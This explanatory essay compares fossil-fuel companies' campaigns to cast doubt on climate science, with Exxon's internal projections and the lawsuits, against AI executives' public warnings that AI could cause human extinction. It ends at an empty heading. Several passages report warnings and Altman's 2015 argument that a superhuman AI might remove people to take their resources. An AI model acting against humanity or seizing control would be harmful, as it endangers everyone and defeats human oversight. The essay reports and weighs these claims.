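# Oil companies' climate denial and AI companies' warnings of catastrophe

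## The contrast and the three readings of it

The climate analogy is the argument that society should act on forecasts of AI catastrophe as it acts on climate projections, before the worst harm has happened. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, asked whether it is too soon to do anything about the great dangers of climate change if they lie later in this century. Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same comparison that October. Hassabis wanted the world to take AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis, and suggested that oversight might start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports the state of climate science to governments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses the analogy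 more harshly, likening people who reject all concern about AI to climate deniers. It adds that AI may leave less room for error, since temperatures rise slowly.

Hassabis also sells AI, which is a problem for the analogy. In the climate case, the industry denied the danger and scientists outside it gave the warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how oil companies paid for industry-funded doubt, meaning research, advocacy or advertising meant to make the evidence of a product's harm look unsettled, while their own researchers projected the warming fairly accurately. In AI, some of the most prominent warnings come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chief executives of all three signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction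 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This was an extinction warning, meaning a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them.

One reason to trust climate projections is that they held up against a rich industry's efforts to discredit them. A forecast repeated by the company selling the product has not been tested in this way. How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the claim behind it is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive would warn with a probability of 60% if AI were dangerous and 50% if it were safe, because alarm is good for business. The ratio is 1.2, and a listener who began with a 10% chance of catastrophe should move to about 12%. If alarm instead cost the company sales, and the probability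 of a warning when AI is safe fell to 10%, the ratio would be 6 and the same listener should move to 40%. Most of the disagreement about motives is over how often executives would warn if AI were safe.

Even a ratio of 1 would mean only that the listener had learned nothing from the executive and had to look elsewhere, not that AI was safe. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. An older objection to the analogy also doesn't depend on who is speaking. When the 2023 statement came out, Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that climate change and pandemics were already hurting millions of people, whereas extinction by AI was "very hypothetical".

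The clearest published statement of the contrast came in April 2026 from AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives met because scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They chose to ask for more research rather than dispute the findings directly. Other industries copied them, he writes, and technology companies still do. In a trial over addictive design in March 2026, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. He argues that AI is an exception because its executives announce that their product might one day wipe out civilisation, which even the nuclear industry never tried. Kayser-Bril thinks they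 do this because it diverts attention from present harms. In the spring of 2023, politicians were busy with discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. In his account, talk of future catastrophe made those harms look small and let the companies claim that only they could control what they had made.

Parts of this are on the public record. Elon Musk and others signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in the training of more powerful systems. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in her address to the European Parliament that September and praised the voluntary rules that seven American companies had accepted. But the full speech fits the story less well than the excerpt. Between the two passages she urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible", and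 she presented voluntary commitments in Europe as a stopgap until the law came into force. If the companies had distracted her from regulating present harms, she would hardly have pressed for the law that regulated those harms. Kayser-Bril adds that she worked to weaken the Act a few months later, but if she did, this speech does not explain why.

He also gets the statement's origin slightly wrong, in a way that favours his thesis. He says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published it as a letter. They signed it, but the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is the work of a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, and von der Leyen credited it to hundreds of developers, academics and experts.

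Kayser-Bril's account of the motive is conjecture. He writes that the chief executives "perhaps" agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting on a spring day in 2023 or, "more likely", saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead. He produces no memo, witness or minutes for either version. The tobacco half of his comparison is much better supported, because litigation eventually revealed what those companies had known. His one precedent for AI is the claim that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California. Even if true, that allegation about one man's motives in 2013 would tell us little about anyone else's in 2023. Kayser-Bril's best circumstantial evidence is that American government documents from 2016 and Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, whereas by 2023 the Commission's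 president was quoting an extinction warning. Official attention may well have shifted, but ChatGPT came out between those dates and would have shifted it with or without a plan.

Whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms is a separate question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with survey respondents and found that people who had encountered apocalyptic warnings still cared about present harms. This is evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public. The result may not hold for legislators, who have limited time and are the people Kayser-Bril is worried about.

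His employer, AlgorithmWatch, does not deny the danger. Seven months earlier, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) said that the organization takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the way extreme positions frame them. Not all of the industry's critics agree that AI companies have broken with the oil companies' methods. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute a month before Kayser-Bril, argued that Big Tech draws on the fossil-fuel playbook. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see a tactic of "deny and delay" in debates over AI as well. They print three calls for caution with the subject blacked out and invite the reader to guess the source of each, which is not easy. The three are testimony on tobacco from 1965, a paper against climate action from 1990, and a 2024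 letter from members of Congress against a California AI bill.

So the AI industry produces both alarm and doubt, and the alarm is the part that needs explaining. People explain it in three ways. The hype reading is that extinction warnings serve to make the product look powerful and so attract money and attention. The capture reading is that they serve to obtain rules that favour the companies giving them. The name comes from regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Kayser-Bril's theory is a version of this reading, because a weaker law on present harms also favours the companies. The incentives reading is that the two industries speak differently because their people, competitors and expected losses differ. AI companies employ many people who feared AI before they had a product to sell, each company expects a rival to build the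 technology anyway, and an executive who expects extinction expects to die too.

| Reading | What the warnings are for | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Making the product look powerful, so that money and attention follow | Warnings grow when a company needs capital. Executives sound more frightened in public than in private. Other firms that profit from belief in AI's power join in. |
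| Capture | Obtaining rules that suit the company, or heading off rules on present harms | Warnings come with proposals that cost rivals more than the company itself. The company fights rules that would bind it. Officials adopt its account of the danger. |
| Incentives | Mostly, telling others what the speaker believes | Warnings predate the product and soften as commercial pressure grows. Private fear is at least as strong as public fear. Speakers keep building and point to their rivals. |

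Among the rivals in the capture row, makers of open-weight models would suffer most from a rule that only a company with tight control over its models can meet. They publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models.

Some of the evidence people cite does not help us choose between the readings. Kayser-Bril emphasizes that no executive who asked for a pause in March 2023 then paused. A cynic would have kept building, but so would a frightened person who thought a less careful competitor would get there first. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives this worry about competitors as one reason the laboratories do not stop. The size of the fortunes at stake does not help either, because a salesman and a sincere founder would both enjoy the money.

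The gap between private and public talk is more useful, because the hype and incentives readings predict opposite gaps. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives soften their language for the press and that he heard the same people express fear privately. Someone using fear as advertising would sound more alarmed in public than in private. This kind of evidence can help distinguish the two readings, but Coxon's is one former employee's account of conversations that nobody else can check, so it should not carry too much weight.

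In late 2024, the newsletter Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* tested another of the predictions, that Big Tech's chief executives would be the most eager to talk about extinction if such talk served their companies' interests. Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm to state outright that AI could end humanity, while most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. This counts against the theory that warnings of catastrophe benefit every AI company, but less so against the narrower theory that they benefit a young company that must raise billions before it makes a profit. The finding is also dated, since in September 2026 the head of Microsoft joined those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in calling for slower development, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).

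None of the readings excludes the others. Coxon insisted that the fear "is not a marketing stunt", and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that it can be sincere and still sell. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, counts the warnings as part of the pitch "intentional or not". He jokes that a technology that could finish off civilisation can presumably manage your office email. His point is hard to dispute, but a hype reading that doesn't require intent is only a claim about effects, and sincere and cynical warnings may have identical effects. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists what companies gain from talk of extinction (good publicity, influence over rules, a distraction from copyright and surveillance, investment), but also notes that well-meaning academics who repeat the talk may promote those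 interests without knowing it. A benefit to the company is therefore poor evidence of a motive. The likelihood ratio depends on the motive, or more exactly on whether the speaker would have said the same thing without believing it.

The contrast is harder to interpret because AI companies' leaders disagree about extreme risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) finds that Meta's leaders rarely address these risks, and that Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, present the strongest counter-narrative among the major companies. Leaders also disagree within Google, where Hassabis signed the extinction statement, while Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, does not discuss extreme risks, according to the institute's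 earlier edition, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of these models, once compared AI to a microwave oven. He was still dismissing the alarm in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on the need to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

People with no AI company to promote also give the warning. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed the 2023 statement. Their role looks much like that of the climate scientists. The fossil-fuel side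 was also divided, since the companies that told the public the science was uncertain employed some of the people who had got it right.

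## How fossil-fuel companies produced doubt

### What the companies knew

The American oil industry heard about global warming from outsiders before it had climate scientists of its own. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives that burning fossil fuels could melt enough ice to put New York under water. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's propaganda, recounted the warning in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers included carbon dioxide in a report on pollution. Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, described the report at the API's annual meeting and told members that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas might change the climate markedly by 2000. Few people remembered the speech until 2018, when the historian Benjamin Franta's *Early oil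 industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* drew attention to it.

The speech is now famous for a line that DeSmog quoted in its headline, *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech*. Ikard was using that line to summarise what the government's advisers had written about pollution in general. He expected their report to "fan emotions, raise fears, and bring demand for action", and much of his speech was about the regulation that might follow. The industry's leaders had therefore heard the forecast by 1965, but the speech doesn't show that they believed it. Three years later they heard it again from consultants they had hired. According to Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar*, the consultants told the API that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot.

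Exxon's research is the best documented. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, briefed the company's top management on a coming "super-interglacial", a climate hotter than any in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then built climate models, often with academic partners. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts. Of the 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers it reviewed, 12 forecast both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide behind them. These documents contained 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections and took the other four from outside research.

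The first test compared each projection's warming per decade with the temperature record from the year of publication to 2019. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval of the difference included zero. This test is unfair to a model that had the physics right but guessed future emissions wrongly. The second test therefore divided the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating (in watts per square metre) that greenhouse gases cause, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

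Implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF the change in forcing. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, Supran and colleagues estimated the forcing as 5.35 × ln(p′/p), where p is the starting concentration and p′ the final one. They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no warming scores zero.

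Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table is counted only once, ten of 12 passed the first and nine passed the second. The widely quoted finding that 63 to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate comes from these counts. Exxon's projections forecast an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 independent academic and government models from the same era forecast 0.19°C. Exxon's own models had an average skill of 72% on the first measure and 75% on the second, compared with 69% on both for the independent models.

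Some projections were less accurate. The earliest, from 1977, overestimated the warming and did worse than a forecast of no change on the second measure. The most famous graph, from a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary, scored 82% on the first measure but only 37% on the second, and it narrowly failed the test of consistency with the temperature record. The graph implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450, or about 3.1°C per doubling by the formula above. That was too high for the period, so the graph's close match with measured temperatures is partly due to errors that offset each other.

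Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did, but not more. Five of the 12 documents were journal articles that anyone could read. ExxonMobil has long cited such publications as proof of its openness, but they also make it hard for the company to claim ignorance. Critics can fairly point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard paid for the study, and that two of its three authors have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against the industry. These ties matter less because the result does not depend on the researchers' judgement, and anyone can repeat the comparison with public temperature records.

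The private forecasts are also unusually good evidence about the climate. An oil company gains nothing by telling its own managers that its product will heat the planet, so it is much more likely to tell them this if it is true than if it is false. Those managers had strong reasons to say something else in public.

### How they made the doubt

The method came from the tobacco industry. In January 1954, the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers and promised to pay for research into smoking and health. An executive at Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". A company can use this strategy without proving its product safe, because people are reluctant to legislate while the question is open. Some people moved from the tobacco industry's cause to the fossil-fuel industry's. *Merchants of Doubt*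 (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows the physicist Frederick Seitz, who helped R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and then co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed global warming.

The oil industry's first known public attempt to cast doubt on global warming was mild. In August 1980 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published a policy booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, which admitted that fossil fuels could warm the planet but called carbon dioxide harmless "in itself" and attributed the concern to "some scientists". Franta, in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*, calls the booklet false and misleading and dates organised disinformation from it, nearly a decade earlier than other historians had. "Disinformation" is a strong word for a passage that concedes the main point, but an earlier warning to the API strengthens his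 case. Six months before the booklet appeared, a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, told the API's task force on carbon dioxide that warming might have major economic consequences by the late 2030s and "globally catastrophic effects" by the late 2060s.

The larger effort began when governments started to take an interest. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the Senate that the warming had begun, and the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An internal Exxon memo that year proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The next year oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition to fight limits on emissions. Common Home, a Georgetown University publication, quotes the coalition's testimony to Congress that there was "still substantial uncertainty" about how much human-induced warming mattered. This was carefully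 worded, since scientists really were uncertain about how much warming to expect, but listeners could easily take it to mean that scientists were uncertain whether there would be any.

The coalition's own experts didn't share the second doubt. In 1995 its technical advisers drafted a primer on the science, with a Mobil scientist as the main author. They wrote that the basis for human influence on the climate was "well established and cannot be denied". They also examined the best-known sceptics' theories and found them unconvincing. The coalition removed the pages on the sceptics before distributing the primer, as Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* in 2009, after the draft surfaced in a lawsuit.

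A leaked plan from April 1998 shows how the industry meant to reach the public. A team from the API, Exxon, Chevron, the power company Southern and several think tanks wrote it a few months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on emissions. The team would count it a victory when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and that recognition became conventional wisdom. It proposed spending about $6 million, mostly on a centre to supply journalists and officials with material. It also wanted to recruit and train five scientists without a long record in the climate debate, presumably because the public already knew whom the usual sceptics worked with. One member of the team ran The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris had helped to set up in 1993 to resist rules on second-hand smoke. When the plan leaked,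 industry representatives said nobody had approved it, so it is good evidence of what the team intended but weaker evidence of what the companies later did.

From the 1970s, Mobil bought space on the opinion pages of the *New York Times* for advertorials, which are advertisements written like editorials. In one from 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 36 advertorials with the companies' internal papers, journal articles and other publications, 187 documents in all. They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Supran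 and Oreskes, quoted in *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), say the company contributed "quietly" to climate science and "loudly" to doubts about it.

When journalists accused ExxonMobil of deception in 2015, the company replied that they had cherry-picked its documents, and it told the public to read the documents and decide. In an opinion article, also published by Harvard University as *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, Supran and Oreskes described their study as taking up that challenge. ExxonMobil commissioned a review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis. She objected to the choice of documents and to Supran and Oreskes coding them themselves when they already had a view of the company. Vijay Swarup, a vice president at ExxonMobil, then published a comment in the same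 journal as the study, complaining that Supran and Oreskes had treated two companies as one. Exxon and Mobil were competitors until they merged in 1999, and many of the advertorials were Mobil's, whereas most of the internal papers were Exxon's.

This last criticism is serious because a company cannot contradict itself through a competitor's advertisements. Supran and Oreskes responded in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), where they examined more advertorials, took the companies separately and stood by their conclusion. Their 2023 paper is more careful with names and attributes the public communications expressing doubt to "Mobil and ExxonMobil Corp", which leaves out Exxon before the merger. But it weakens its case by describing Lee Raymond as the head of Mobil in 1997, when he gave a speech asking whether the earth was really warming.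 Raymond ran Exxon, so his speech is direct evidence that Exxon's chief executive cast doubt on warming before the merger, after his company's scientists had spent two decades forecasting it.

ExxonMobil continued in the same way after the merger, so the objection about two companies doesn't help it there. Supran and colleagues match public statements with the scientists' own results:

| Question | What company scientists reported | What company leaders and publications told the public |
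|---|---|---|
| Is an ice age coming? | In 1977 Black's briefing forecast a "super-interglacial" instead. | In 1997 Raymond said that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. |
| When will human-caused warming show? | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 gave a median date of 2000, give or take five years. | In 2004 ExxonMobil said that uncertainties still limited any objective measure of the human role. |
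| Are climate models any good? | In 1982 Exxon forecast 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million than at 450. | In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said "the models simply are not that good". |
| How much carbon can the world burn? | Five studies from 1982 to 2005 implied limits between 251 and 716 billion tonnes for the rest of this century. | Supran and colleagues know of no warning to investors or customers. |

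The comparison with Tillerson is the least fair of the four. He referred to "climate effects", which could include rainfall and storms in particular places, whereas the 1982 graph gave only a global average temperature. The 2004 statement is harder to defend. By then the date Exxon's own scientists had predicted had passed, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had announced that it could detect the human influence on the climate.

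### Who paid, and what the money bought

Producing doubt cost ExxonMobil little relative to its earnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated in 2007 that the company had given nearly $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to 43 organisations that disputed climate science or opposed action on climate change. That is about $2 million a year, and the company earned $36 billion in 2005 alone. Think tanks gave the message a source other than an oil company. In 2004, the Cato Institute, which had received money from ExxonMobil, published a report on the supposed consensus of the 1970s that the world was cooling. Supran and colleagues cite a count of research papers from 1965 to 1977 in which only about 14% predicted cooling.

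Much larger sums circulate, and most come from a misreading of the sociologist Robert Brulle. His *Institutionalizing delay* (2014) used tax records to study 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income was a little over $900 million a year, which newspapers turned into a billion dollars a year spent on climate denial. Brulle objected that his figure was the organisations' total income. Large think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation also work on taxes, schools and defence, and nobody knows what share of the money went to climate. He could trace $558 million in grants from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010, less than a tenth of the organisations' total income over those years, and not all of the grant money was for climate work.

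Brulle's findings also suggest that oil companies were not the only funders. Most of the foundations were conservative and generally opposed regulation. Traceable grants from ExxonMobil and from foundations linked to the Koch family, which owns refineries and pipelines, declined after 2007. Over the same years, a growing share of the money passed through Donors Trust, a fund that hides the names of its donors. Brulle could not tell whether the same donors were now giving through Donors Trust. The tax records also leave out anything a company paid directly instead of through a foundation.

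In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), another sociologist, Justin Farrell, used a computer to analyse more than 40,000 texts that 164 organisations had produced between 1993 and 2013. Groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations put more weight than the rest on themes such as the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants, and their writing diverged further from the others' over time. This correlation could arise because companies paid think tanks to adopt their position or because they funded ones that already held it. In both cases, the money helps spread the position.

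The campaign fairly clearly influenced press coverage. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, in *Balance as bias* (2004), sampled articles in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, though scientists were far from evenly divided. The think tanks supplied an opposing view to reporters who were trained to quote both sides. Public opinion then split by party. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether global warming had begun grew from roughly ten percentage points in 2001 to roughly forty in 2010.

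The effect of this doubt on policy is hard to isolate. When President Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, State Department officials prepared notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition which said he had done so partly "based on input from you". Even if the officials were flattering the lobbyists, the notes are strong evidence that the coalition had influence. But the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and senators from coal and car states already knew their voters would dislike higher energy prices. Doubt about the science gave them a respectable reason for a vote that many would have cast anyway. It probably delayed action by years, though nobody has shown how many.

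### From denying the science to resisting the policy

Open denial eventually became embarrassing. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in the late 1990s, Shell followed, and the coalition closed in 2002. ExxonMobil said in 2008 that it would stop funding several groups whose position on climate might distract from the search for solutions. In January 2009 Tillerson came out in favour of a carbon tax, a charge on fossil fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release. Economists had recommended one for years. But as late as 2013 Tillerson still said in public that there were uncertainties about the principal drivers of climate change.

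The support for a carbon tax was at least partly real. In 2017 ExxonMobil became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed to tax carbon and return the money to citizens, and the following year it pledged $1 million to a campaign for the plan. But the original plan would also have benefited oil companies by replacing many regulations on emissions and ending lawsuits over past emissions. (The council later dropped the protection from lawsuits.) A company that sells natural gas can also benefit from a carbon tax, since the tax falls more heavily on coal.

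In 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, published a recording of Keith McCoy, a lobbyist and senior director in ExxonMobil's Washington office, who thought he was on a video call with a recruiter. McCoy said "the cynical side" of him knew that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that the carbon tax gave the company a "talking point" when people asked what it supported. He also said that ExxonMobil had fought aggressively against "some of the science" and had joined "shadow groups" to oppose early efforts on climate. He added that none of this was illegal and that the company had been looking after its shareholders. The chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said that the remarks did not represent ExxonMobil's position. McCoy also apologised, and the Climate Leadership Council suspended the company's membership.

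McCoy may have been showing off to get a better job, and one lobbyist's account doesn't prove what the company's board believed. But his account fits the record, because twelve years of official support had not brought a federal carbon tax any closer. BP is a clearer example. It also supported a carbon price in principle, but in 2018 it gave about $13 million to defeat a carbon fee on the ballot in Washington state. BP argued that the measure was badly designed and exempted other large polluters. BP may be right about that, but a company can avoid ever paying a carbon price if it supports the idea and opposes each actual proposal.

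An industry can admit that its product is dangerous and still block laws that would limit it. AI executives themselves say their product is dangerous, but this doesn't show whether their companies lobby against such laws.

The later strategy also included advertising about solutions. For years ExxonMobil promoted fuel made from algae as an answer to climate change. Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the programme, said in a deposition for the state of Massachusetts that the claims in a 2018 press release about it were "patently false" and that he had told the company so. This comes from Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article that argues for the lawsuits, and the state's lawyers chose the passages of testimony. Sworn testimony from an employee is still better evidence than most outsiders have about a company's advertising. The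 article also describes a 1992 Exxon paper that concluded thinner Arctic ice would make offshore drilling easier and cheaper, which suggests that someone at Exxon believed the warming forecasts enough to plan around them.

### The lawsuits in 2026

The Massachusetts case is one of nearly 40 pending in the United States, according to Mother Jones' *Big Oil Is Getting Sued for Heat Deaths* (2026). Most of the plaintiffs are states, cities and counties that want oil companies to pay for damage from climate change because the companies hid what they knew. At least five cases, from Massachusetts, Vermont, Connecticut, the District of Columbia and Honolulu, have reached discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Litigation opened the tobacco companies' files, and it has begun to open the oil companies' files too. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*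 (Kusnetz, 2026) reported in October on Massachusetts court filings that include previously undisclosed papers about the company's internal deliberations.

The companies deny wrongdoing and have won some of the cases against them. New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 on claims that it had misled investors about the cost of future climate rules, and the judge found for the company. That case was about accounting, and he said that his ruling did not absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. Courts have since dismissed suits by Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey without deciding whether anybody lied. They held that federal law bars the suits, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future* explains.

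The same question has now reached the Supreme Court, which heard an appeal by ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor on 5 October 2026. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, had sued both companies in 2018. The companies argued that pollution across state lines is a federal matter and that 90,000 municipalities could bring similar claims if Boulder's went ahead. Boulder's lawyer answered that the suit was over deception and that the companies could sell as much fuel as they liked to customers who knew the consequences. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the suits against tobacco and opioid companies and called it "chapter three", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the court's precedents treated air and water pollution differently. Justice Samuel Alito did not take part,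 so the court could split four to four, which would let Boulder's case continue. The justices might also decide that the appeal came too early, which they discussed for much of the argument, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. A ruling should come by summer 2027.

The industry is asking legislatures for protection. Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana have passed laws that shield fossil-fuel companies from lawsuits over greenhouse gases, and Republicans in Congress have proposed a national version with the API's support. The industry also still seems to speak through other organisations. *25 groups urging Supreme Court to kill climate case* (Clark, 2026) describes a report that found ties to oil and gas companies among the groups that had filed briefs on the companies' side.

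No jury has yet decided whether an oil company deceived the public about the climate. Two Native American tribes in Washington state may get one of the first verdicts. They accuse ExxonMobil, Chevron and others of playing down the dangers for decades. In November 2026, an appeals court official refused the companies a quick review of the decision to let the cases proceed. Riley (2026) reported in *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits* that the judge had set the trial for February 2028, although the companies had asked for October 2029.

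## What AI executives have said about extinction

### Before the companies

People feared that machines could wipe out humanity before DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace recalls trying to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who worked on the danger, in 2008. She was deciding how to spend her life and wanted a clearer explanation of why his plan was good. The next year she stayed with people who shared his worry and found about twenty of them in the South Bay, near San Francisco.

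Hardly anyone was making money from the idea. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. The book became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

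Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was debating superintelligence with Yudkowsky by October 2013. Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, dates his concern from a 62-page discussion of strategy that month. Amodei had trained as a biologist, and he says he joined the AI field only in 2014. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee working on safety, he said on a podcast that the people then building AI took safety seriously, and he asked of the organisations that would come later, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" In 2026 he asked governments much the same question.

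Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He called it "our biggest existential threat" and was inclined to support national or international oversight. He then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks. When he first gave these warnings, Musk had no AI company of his own to promote. But he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in early 2014, so Alexander is slightly wrong to write that he had no business ventures in AI.

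Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that the machine would not need to be evil, because it might remove people to get the resources they use, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. Altman could not say whether this was ten or a hundred years away, but he thought it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because it was probably distant. In the second part of the post, he asked governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". In December 2015, he and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI.

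In between, Altman made the remark that critics quote most, telling a conference in June 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said that day that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The remark may have been a joke, as some people believe, but he had made the same claim seriously and at length four months earlier.

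These dates rule out the theory that executives invented the danger to sell AI. As a reader pointed out beneath Grace's post, they don't show that nobody has used it for that purpose since. Some of the early statements are also stronger evidence than others. In 2013, Amodei was arguing with a few enthusiasts about a technology he did not work on, and it is hard to see what he stood to gain. Altman wrote his post less than a year before starting an AI company with Musk, a billionaire who already had the same fear, so a cynic could read the post as an attempt to impress him. Even so, warning that a technology may exterminate humanity is a strange way to prepare to start a business in it, and nobody had yet shown that this approach worked.

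### The statement of 2023

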